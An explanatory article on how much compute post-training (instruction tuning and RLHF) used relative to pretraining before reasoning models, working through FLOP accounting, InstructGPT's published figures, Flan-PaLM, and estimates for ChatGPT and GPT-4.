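# Post-training compute as a small fraction of pretraining before reasoning models

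## What post-training is and how its compute is counted

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful. They train it on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of its answers and, more recently, on tasks that a computer can check automatically. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023, though the practice is older.

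Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer, appeared in September 2024. For earlier models, people generally put post-training compute at about one percent of pretraining compute. This figure comes from a few published numbers, chiefly those for OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT, and people have inferred that it also applies to ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also depends on what one counts and in which unit.

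### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to Jeb Bush as governor of Florida, John McCain's Senate seat, a deadline in a law on internet gambling, and a definition of the year 2009. Nothing in pretraining rewards stopping after the right answer, because web pages rarely stop there.

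The usual first step of post-training is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Developers collect prompts, pair them with good answers and continue training with the same next-token objective as before. For the 2006 prompt, a hired writer might supply "George W. Bush was president in 2006", and training would make each token of that sentence more likely after that prompt. After training on many such pairs, the model answers questions it has not seen instead of just continuing their text.

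Writing good answers is slow work, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the instruction-tuned model generates several answers to the same prompt. Suppose that one of them names Bush and gives the dates of his two terms, while another names Bush and wanders off to Florida. A labeller prefers the answer with the dates. From many such choices developers train a reward model: a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the score. For a preferred answer with score s₁ and a rejected answer with score s₂, the training loss is

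−log σ(s₁ − s₂),

where the logistic function σ turns the gap between the scores into the predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. A gap of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73 percent, and training widens the gap where people's choices are consistent. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

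In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates a fresh answer to the 2006 prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person needs to read these answers. Since the reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement, Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted from its instruction-tuned starting point. Lambert's example of a model post-trained by a process of this general kind is Tülu 3 405B, which is built on Llama 3.1. It replies that George W. Bush was the president, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

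### Counting operations

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Because the totals are so large, researchers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gave the rule of thumb that nearly everyone now uses to count compute. When a model with N parameters processes one token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 2N FLOP. This forward pass is all that generation requires. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND FLOP for D tokens.

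Pretraining a hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 6,900 petaflop/s-days. Generating a thousand-token answer with that model would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, three billion times less.

The rule leaves out some small terms and the part of attention that compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this part because their models were wide compared with the length of their texts. The same holds for InstructGPT, where prompt and answer together had to fit into about two thousand tokens. The rule is less accurate for very long chains of thought.

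Instruction tuning is ordinary training, so each of its tokens costs 6N, exactly as in pretraining. An RLHF token costs more.

### The cost of one RLHF token

The standard algorithm for RLHF in this period was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). In PPO, the model being trained, called the policy, generates a batch of answers, then the algorithm updates the policy on that batch, and the two steps repeat.

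For the update, PPO needs to know whether each token turned out better or worse than expected. A further network, the value model, supplies the expectation by predicting the reward from the text so far. The difference between outcome and expectation is the advantage, A. PPO also tracks ρ, the probability that the updated policy gives to a token divided by the probability the token had when the policy generated it. The quantity to maximise is

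min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits. With ε at 0.2, a good token earns nothing more once it has become 20 percent likelier than it was, so a single batch has little pull to drag the policy far from where it started. This restraint is what makes it reasonable to go over the same batch several times.

Four models therefore take part, as *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them. The policy and a frozen reference model both start as copies of the instruction-tuned model, and the reference serves to measure drift. The reward model stays frozen too, while the value model starts as a copy of it and goes on training. If all four have N parameters, the bill for one token looks like this:

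| Step | Model | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the answer | Policy | 2N |
| Score the answer | Reward model | 2N |
| Measure drift from the start | Reference model | 2N |
| Update | Policy | 6N |
| Update | Value model | 6N |
| Total | | 18N |

*ReaL* (Mei, Fu et al., 2024) breaks the same procedure into six calls. The extra call is a separate forward pass in which the value model makes its predictions before any update, and including it would bring the total to 20N.

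Either way, an RLHF token takes about three times as much compute as a pretraining token. If the RLHF run uses T tokens, the ratio of its compute to that of pretraining is 18NT / 6ND, or 3T/D, which doesn't depend on model size. For this ratio to be one percent, RLHF must use one token for every 300 in pretraining. For the invented model above, that is 3.3 billion tokens, or about 6.7 million prompt-answer pairs of 500 tokens each. The ratio is low because RLHF uses far fewer tokens than pretraining, even though each one takes more compute.

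*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), which describes Microsoft's system for RLHF training, suggests that a working run could need few tokens. The reinforcement learning step of its benchmark used 135 million tokens of prompts and answers on Meta's OPT models, which had been pretrained on about 180 billion tokens. Since the reward model in the paper's worked examples was tiny, each token took about 10N FLOPs, and the step comes to roughly 0.13 percent of pretraining compute. This figure is calculated from the paper's settings, not measured. The benchmark was also meant to demonstrate speed, so it is weak evidence of how much compute a company would use for a product.

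The 18N figure rests on several assumptions, and the one that fails most often is that all the models are the same size. Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with reward and value models of only 6 billion, partly to save compute, which lowers the total to a little over 10N. *HybridFlow* (2024) mentions setups in which a policy of 7 billion parameters is trained with reward and value models of 70 billion, which raises the total to 90N.

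The count also assumes a single update on each token. Going over every batch four times would quadruple the two update lines and raise the total to 54N, though Ouyang and colleagues made only one pass. Some generated tokens may also never enter an update, because developers may throw answers away. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts sampled tokens at 2N and updated tokens at 6N, separately. Some recipes also add other work to the loop. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in eight pretraining examples for each answer to keep the model from losing older skills, and each token in those examples takes the ordinary 6N. If the examples were only as long as the prompt and answer, they would add 48N per RLHF token, several times the compute of the reinforcement learning itself.

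Newer methods use less compute per token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model and compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. If an automatic check also replaces the reward model, the total falls to 10N, the figure in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Removing the reference model lowers it to 8N, as in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). This is about the minimum for a token that the policy both generates and trains on, since generation takes 2N and training takes 6N, and it is still a third more than a pretraining token takes.

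### Ratio and share

Two measures of the size of post-training are easy to confuse. The post-training ratio, r, is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute. The post-training share is post-training compute divided by total training compute, or r/(1 + r).

If post-training uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, its share of the total is 0.99 percent. At a ratio of 10 percent the share is 9.1 percent, and at 100 percent, when both phases use the same compute, it is 50 percent. The ratio has no upper limit, but the share always stays below 100 percent. Confusing the two makes little difference for the models of 2022 but can mislead by a factor of two or more for those of 2026.

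### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Developers often report how long their chips ran rather than how many operations the chips performed. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the utilisation, the fraction of the chip's top speed that a job achieves. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute, counted operations directly where possible. Elsewhere it multiplied GPU time by an assumed utilisation, usually 33 percent. Its estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

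Such agreement is harder to get for RLHF because generation uses chips inefficiently. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. In generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read all the parameters again for every new token and spends much of its time waiting for memory. Generating many answers in parallel helps, but the answers differ in length, and chips sit idle until the longest is done.

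Yao and colleagues put generation at about 20 percent of the computation in their pipeline, which fits 2N out of 10N, but warned that it could still take much of the running time. Measurements support this warning. In tests for *OpenRLHF* (2024), generation took 80 percent of the training time with a 7-billion-parameter model. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts the share at more than 68.4 percent, and *OPPO* (2025) reports GPU utilisation below 40 percent during generation on three types of chip.

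Counting in GPU-hours instead of FLOP can change the ratio a lot. Suppose that all four models are the same size, that scoring and updating run as efficiently as pretraining, and that generation takes two-thirds of the time. Generation is then 11 percent of the FLOP. The whole run uses 18N FLOP per token but occupies the chips for as long as 48N FLOP per token of pretraining would, so a post-training ratio of 1 percent in FLOP becomes 2.7 percent in GPU-hours. If generation takes 80 percent of the time, it becomes 4.4 percent. Lambert gives the same warning with a comparison of recent models in GPU-hours, noting that reinforcement learning spends much of its time sampling, so its share of the FLOP is smaller than its share of the hours.

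Compute measured in dollars also depends on prices. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, estimates what OpenAI's models cost by converting FLOP into GPU-hours at an assumed utilisation, then applying a rental price of about $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip. The costs that Yao and colleagues quoted on Microsoft's cloud in 2023 work out at about $4 an hour for the older A100. If pretraining and post-training run on different chips, or a year apart, the ratio in dollars will differ from the ratio in GPU-hours. A dollar budget may also include the wages of the people who write and rank answers, which a FLOP count leaves out.

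### Final runs and development

The count also depends on which runs it includes. Final-run compute is the compute used by the training runs that produced the released model, while development compute covers the experiments, failed runs, training-data generation and evaluation behind them. Lambert similarly distinguishes developing a post-training recipe from applying it, and thinks development takes more resources. Pretraining also requires development compute, so a fair ratio includes it for both stages or for neither. Comparing all of a team's post-training compute with only the final pretraining run would overstate post-training's share.

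Many compute counts from these years leave out post-training. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, plotted models by training compute, including some trained with RLHF. It left out the FLOP used in fine-tuning on the grounds that they were hard to estimate and only a small fraction of pretraining. This was a sensible shortcut for a plot that spans many orders of magnitude, but the count assumes that post-training compute was small, so it can't be used as evidence that it was.

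## 2022: the figures published for InstructGPT and Flan-PaLM

OpenAI made InstructGPT from its base model GPT-3, using a method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had people choose between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to about 65,000 of these choices, and trained language models against it with PPO. In 61 percent of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by Reddit users. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate written summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

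Stiennon and colleagues listed the compute and labour their work required among its limitations. Reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Assuming the GPUs were Nvidia V100s, which perform at most 125 trillion operations per second, and ran at between a tenth and a third of that speed, the run used 4 to 13 petaflop/s-days. Pretraining a model of that size on 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3, takes about 140. On those assumptions, the post-training ratio was between 3 and 10 percent, so it wasn't obvious in 2020 that RLHF would need little compute compared with pretraining.

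### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the same method from one task to instructions of every kind. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out an earlier instruction-following model on OpenAI's website. GPT-3's users rarely wrote instructions, so the contractors had written the first ones used to train that earlier model. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions and brainstorming made up about another quarter.

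The three training steps used these data:

| Step | Training prompts | What people supplied | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt | 16 passes |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers | 1 pass |
| RLHF | 31,144 | Nothing | About 8 generated answers per prompt |

These are very small datasets for a model pretrained on 300 billion tokens. The written answers averaged 38 tokens on the contractors' own prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. Together they total roughly 600,000 tokens, about the length of five novels.

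Ouyang and colleagues trained the models for sixteen passes over this small amount of text because the later passes still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. After the first pass, the models were already getting worse at predicting answers they hadn't seen, a standard sign of overfitting. In the RLHF step, the model then wrote 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512. Prompts and answers were each limited to about a thousand tokens.

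### What the labellers preferred

Labellers compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with a few examples of good behaviour. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only facts from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT's answers included invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

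Ouyang and colleagues tested two reasons for discounting these results a little. The test prompts came from people who were already using an instruction-following model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and the labellers were judging what they had trained the model to do. The results were much the same on prompts written for GPT-3, and with a second group of labellers who had supplied no training data.

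InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, and it often answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories.

### The published compute

In discussing how much compute alignment requires, Ouyang and colleagues reported the compute for two of their runs alongside GPT-3's. The percentages are each run's compute divided by GPT-3's.

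| Run (175 billion parameters) | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF, with some pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |
| Both post-training runs | 64.9 | 1.8% |

The pretraining figure comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. It is a 6ND count, which leaves out attention, typically less than 10 percent of the compute in models like these.

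Adding the two post-training runs together slightly overstates the compute behind the final model. The RLHF run started from a separate model, not the one that took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train. That separate model had made only two passes over the written answers, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in, which should have taken less than 1 petaflop/s-day. The post-training runs that led to the final model therefore total closer to 1.7 percent of pretraining compute.

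The sum also omits the reward model and the experiments. The reward model, with 6 billion parameters and a single pass over its data, took at most about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day, even if every prompt came with nine answers of the maximum length. The experiments took more. Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates for instruction tuning at the largest size, and if each trial was a full run, this search alone took about 25 petaflop/s-days, five times the figure in the table. They also trained two smaller sizes and several models for comparison. They said only that data collection and compute, "including experimental runs", came to a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. The figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 also excludes its experiments.

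OpenAI repeated the result twice that year as a rounder figure. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) put the procedure at less than 2 percent of the compute and data used for pretraining. *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) put it at less than 2 percent of GPT-3's pretraining compute and also reported about 20,000 hours of human feedback, which is about ten years of full-time work for one person, or 500 hours for each of 40 contractors. Both statements describe the same family of models, so they confirm how OpenAI interpreted its own numbers but don't provide a second measurement.

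### The alignment tax

Some of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to limiting a side effect of RLHF rather than to learning human preferences. When Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 with plain RLHF, it got better at following instructions but worse at several standard tests of language ability. They called this loss an alignment tax, and worried that developers would avoid any technique that made their models less capable.

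Their remedy was the pretraining text mixed into the RLHF run, eight randomly drawn passages for each answer the model wrote. The combined quantity to maximise was

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

The first part of the objective is ordinary RLHF, where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. The second part is ordinary pretraining on a passage z, weighted by γ. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, called the method PPO-ptx, and named the models trained with it InstructGPT.

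The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. SQuAD and DROP contain questions about a passage, and some of the DROP questions require arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a short text.

| Test | GPT-3 | Plain RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (version 2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
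| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF eliminated the drop in performance on SQuAD and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It also reversed most of the drop on translation and DROP. It helped less when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, plain RLHF lowered the score to 13.1, and mixing in pretraining text raised it only to 15.2.

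Raising β to hold the model closer to its starting point would have been a less compute-intensive remedy, since it needs no extra text. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the smallest model, with values up to a hundred times the usual one, but the scores didn't fully recover and the reward fell sharply. Labellers liked the models about equally with and without pretraining text mixed in, but mixing it in took more compute.

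### Where the 60 petaflop/s-days went

Ouyang and colleagues reported the 60 petaflop/s-days only as a total, but their appendix gives enough settings to estimate a rough breakdown. The estimate below is not from the paper, and it assumes that every piece of text, whether a pretraining passage or a prompt with its answer, filled the model's window of 2,048 tokens.

| Part of the run | Estimated petaflop/s-days |
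|---|---|
| Training on 2,048,000 pretraining passages | 51 |
| Training on 256,000 answers | 6.4 |
| Generating the answers | 2.1 |
| Measuring drift from the starting model | 2.1 |
| Reward and value models | 0.3 |
| Total | 62 |

The first line is 2,048,000 passages × 2,048 tokens × 6 operations × 175 billion parameters, or 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total is within a few percent of the published 60 petaflop/s-days, a closer match than such a crude method would usually give. If the reconstruction is right, more than four-fifths of the compute went into preserving what GPT-3 could already do, and only about 11 petaflop/s-days, or 0.3 percent of pretraining, went into learning from preferences.

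Even 0.3 percent is probably too high. Prompts averaged 166 tokens and answers were limited to about a thousand, so the text can't have filled the context windows. The preference part of training would take about 6 petaflop/s-days if every answer ran to the maximum length, and about 2, or 0.05 percent of pretraining, if answers were 200 tokens long.

The appendix doesn't make clear whether the pretraining passages filled their windows, but the figure for instruction tuning offers a hint. Sixteen passes over 12,725 examples would take 5.1 petaflop/s-days if each example counts as a full window, and only about 1.1 at the examples' actual average length. The published figure of 4.9 is nearer the first, so OpenAI seems to have counted whole windows, including the empty space. The conclusion about preferences doesn't depend much on this. Even with full windows throughout, learning from preferences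 accounts for only 11 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, and the pretraining text is the only other large item in the run.

A more serious doubt is whether OpenAI counted operations at all. If it derived the 60 from the time its chips were busy, slow generation could account for part of the remainder. The match with the 4.9 doesn't show which method OpenAI used, because the two give similar answers for ordinary training.

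Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made a similar outside estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, working from the sizes of InstructGPT's datasets and also assuming full windows. They put instruction tuning at 0.14 percent of pretraining compute and reinforcement learning at 0.17 percent, or 0.31 percent in all. They assumed that each RLHF token took as much compute as a pretraining token, and they did not count the pretraining text mixed into RLHF. Adding the generation and drift steps raises their 0.17 to about 0.3. The pretraining text accounts for almost all of the remaining difference between their total and the 1.8 percent in OpenAI's own figures.

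The 2022 figures therefore support two defensible estimates of GPT-3's post-training compute as a share of its pretraining compute. Training the model to follow instructions and give answers its labellers preferred took perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 percent, or 1.7 or 1.8 percent if the training also had to avoid damaging its other abilities.

### Flan-PaLM

Google published its own ratio that autumn, for instruction tuning alone. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes Flan, a method that turns existing research datasets into instructions with answers. Google's researchers applied it to PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, using more than 1,800 tasks, some with worked reasoning. This took 0.2 percent of PaLM's pretraining compute. The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, did better than PaLM on tasks it had not seen and answered questions that PaLM tended just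 to repeat.

Flan-PaLM's 0.2 percent is close to the 0.13 percent for instruction tuning at OpenAI, even though the two companies used very different data. PaLM's pretraining on 780 billion tokens took about 29,000 petaflop/s-days by the usual rule, so 0.2 percent of it is about 58. Google thus used roughly as much compute for Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning as OpenAI did for InstructGPT's entire RLHF run. Flan-PaLM's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute is eight times lower only because PaLM's pretraining took eight times as much compute as GPT-3's.

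More compute on instruction tuning did not necessarily make a better assistant. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on an earlier, smaller Flan collection and kept the version that had seen 896,000 examples. Their own instruction-tuned model saw only about 204,000 (12,725 examples, 16 times each), yet labellers rated it higher. Labellers also preferred the full InstructGPT to the Flan-trained model 78 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that this was because research datasets consist largely of classification and question answering, which are easy to grade but made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

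Some further training in 2022 used a larger share of compute. Google trained PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific and mathematical text to produce Minerva, a model for quantitative problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 10 percent as many chip-hours as PaLM's pretraining. Because Minerva was trained on a large new body of text, its training was more like extra pretraining than like the making of an assistant. The low ratio was therefore a feature of instruction tuning and RLHF, not of all further training on a base model.

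### The price of alignment

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that making a model more aligned cost little compared with pretraining it. Since their smallest model had beaten one more than a hundred times its size, they argued that further investment in aligning existing models was "more cost-effective than training larger models", at least for their customers' tasks. By August, OpenAI was saying that alignment-focused fine-tuning still offered many easy improvements and that it hoped other companies would spend more on it.

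Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 would have needed more than 3,900 times as much pretraining compute to match InstructGPT's gain in human preference. They thought this figure overstated the benefit, because InstructGPT had been trained specifically to improve human preference. They found no gain on many ordinary language benchmarks.

The two findings fit together if post-training mostly brought out abilities the models already had. OpenAI took this view in January, saying that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 had but that were hard to elicit by prompting. It argued this partly on the grounds that a procedure using under 2 percent of the compute and data has limited capacity to teach anything new. That is some evidence, but a small amount of training can teach a lot if the examples are well chosen. The flat benchmark scores are better evidence, as is InstructGPT's ability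 to follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, when its post-training data contained very little of either.

The large gain from the first 2 percent doesn't show how much another 2 percent would have helped. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of RLHF for their smallest model, and its scores on SQuAD and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them.

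Compute was also only part of the effort that went into InstructGPT. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who had co-led the InstructGPT team, distinguished between lost performance, development effort and delay before release. Development effort includes researchers' time and pay for human feedback as well as compute. In his terms, mixing in pretraining text removed most of a performance tax but added a development tax of about 50 petaflop/s-days. The 20,000 hours of feedback also count as a development tax.

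The figures are also for research models, not quite the ones customers used. The InstructGPT models on sale in January 2022 were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method. OpenAI published no compute figures for them in that announcement.

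## 2022 to 2023: what can be inferred about ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI published no compute figures for ChatGPT (released in November 2022) or GPT-4 (released in March 2023). It did outline how it post-trained both models, and outsiders have estimated GPT-4's pretraining compute. Any figure for the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute in either model has to rely on those outlines and estimates, and on InstructGPT's ratio of 1.8 percent.

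### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT, made by the same methods with "slight differences in the data collection setup". ChatGPT was fine-tuned from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. For instruction tuning, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. To train the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then used the reward model to fine-tune the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

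InstructGPT is therefore a good guide to ChatGPT's training recipe, but a weaker guide to its ratio of post-training to pretraining compute. If OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3.5 on three times as many tokens as GPT-3, one round of InstructGPT's post-training would have used 0.6 percent of pretraining compute, and three rounds would have used 1.8 percent, the same as for InstructGPT. OpenAI did not disclose the number of tokens or rounds.

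OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains even less about scale. OpenAI withheld details of the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. An attached system card, a document on the model's risks, outlines the post-training, which follows InstructGPT's three steps.

OpenAI also used GPT-4 to supply some of the feedback during PPO. Copies of GPT-4, which OpenAI called rule-based reward models, classified answers to certain safety-related prompts using a rubric written by people. The categories included a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal and disallowed content. Training then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and penalised needless refusals of harmless ones.

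GPT-4 also produced comparisons for the ordinary reward model. It answered a prompt, listed any invented facts in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times. If the check found no invented facts, OpenAI added the original to its data as the rejected answer and the rewrite as the preferred one.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the seven months before release testing and retraining it. More than 50 outside experts probed early versions for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI used some of their findings as training data. The GPT-4 system card compares two post-trained versions, an early one tuned to follow instructions and the one released in March 2023, so there was more than one round of post-training.

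Post-training changed GPT-4's behaviour much more than its knowledge. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, measures to reduce invented facts raised accuracy to about 60 percent, from 30 percent for an earlier version. After post-training, the model's confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right. These results don't show how much compute OpenAI used, but they fit the view that post-training mostly drew on abilities acquired in pretraining.

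### Epoch AI's ratio of 100 to 1

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the best-known general figure, which is that until recently most language models were trained with 100 times more pretraining than post-training compute. Its example is GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, with around $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Epoch counted only final training runs.

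Epoch AI gives no source for the 100-to-1 ratio, although the article has twelve notes on other points. Epoch AI's database of models has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, which could support such a ratio, but the article doesn't cite it. An earlier Epoch AI article on how far reasoning training could scale doesn't discuss the ratio either. But the claim that reasoning techniques can save about 90 percent of pretraining compute does have a source, Epoch AI's published comparison of benchmark scores.

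The $2 million figure for GPT-4.5 looks like $200 million divided by a hundred, so it isn't a second piece of evidence for the 1 percent ratio. The $200 million is also uncertain. A note to the same article puts the model's training cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI separately assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. If post-training did cost $2 million, the ratio would be 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

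Epoch argued that developers could multiply post-training compute many times over before it added much to the total. The exact starting share hardly matters to that argument, which would hold at 0.3 percent or 3 percent of pretraining compute. The round figure of "100 times" is best read as covering about that range, which includes both InstructGPT's 1.8 percent and the roughly 0.3 percent that went into learning from instructions and preferences.

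Although there are several other statements of "one or two percent," they have a narrow basis. OpenAI's "less than 2 percent" and Davidson and colleagues' 0.31 percent both come from InstructGPT, and Google's figure for Flan-PaLM leaves out RLHF. The published figures from these years for a general-purpose assistant trained with RLHF therefore all come from one project, with the possible exception of Epoch's ratio.

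### What one percent of GPT-4 would buy

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's pretraining took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 243,000 petaflop/s-days, 67 times as much as GPT-3's. If the one percent figure held for GPT-4, its RLHF would have used about 2,430 petaflop/s-days. That is about 37 times the compute of InstructGPT's two post-training runs and two-thirds of the compute used for GPT-3's entire pretraining.

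Turning this into answers requires a parameter count, and the only detailed one comes from a leak. In 2023 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters but used only some of them for each token. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* summarises the leaked details. According to the leak, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was pretrained on about 13 trillion tokens. The parameters included 16 "experts" of 111 billion each, two of which processed any given token. Together with the parameters that every token used, about 280 billion were active per token. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this.

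The usual rule gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to Epoch AI's estimate. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch worked from second-hand reports of GPT-4's hardware and training time, which may come from the same leak. Epoch's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain class of estimates, for which the 90 percent interval extends a factor of 31 in either direction.

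The table shows how much training 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP would allow under four versions of RLHF, assuming N is 280 billion. These are calculations from the unconfirmed figures, not reports of what OpenAI did.

| Version of RLHF | FLOP per token | Tokens | Prompt-answer pairs of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward and value models | 10N | 75 billion | 150 million |
| All four models the size of GPT-4 | 18N | 42 billion | 83 million |
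| Same, with four passes over each batch | 54N | 14 billion | 28 million |
| Same, with one pass and eight pretraining passages per answer | 66N | 11 billion | 23 million |

InstructGPT's RLHF run used 256,000 answers, and the smallest number in the last column is about 90 times that. If OpenAI kept InstructGPT's exact recipe, including the pretraining text, and every passage and answer filled the 2,048-token window, one percent of pretraining compute would be enough for about 6 million answers, 25 times as many as InstructGPT used.

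Model size cancels out of the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, so the number of answers that one percent of pretraining compute allows depends mainly on the post-training recipe and the number of pretraining tokens. An error in the leaked estimate of 13 trillion tokens would therefore matter more than an error in the parameter count.

### Would OpenAI have needed that many answers?

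People don't read the answers generated during RLHF, so OpenAI didn't need 83 million human judgements to train on 83 million answers. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 answers for the reward model, about as many as the model later generated in RLHF, and the whole project used some 20,000 hours of human feedback. If human feedback had grown in proportion to the number of RLHF answers, 6 million answers would have taken about half a million hours. That would have cost $7 million to $12 million at the $15 to $25 an hour given in *InstructGPT and RLHF*, Dataku's blog post on the training data. For 83 million answers, it would have taken 6.5 million hours and cost $100 million to $160 million.

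OpenAI could plausibly have paid the first bill but seems very unlikely to have paid the second. To reach one percent with the 18N version, it would therefore have had to score far more answers per human judgement than it did for InstructGPT, or get more of the judgements from models.

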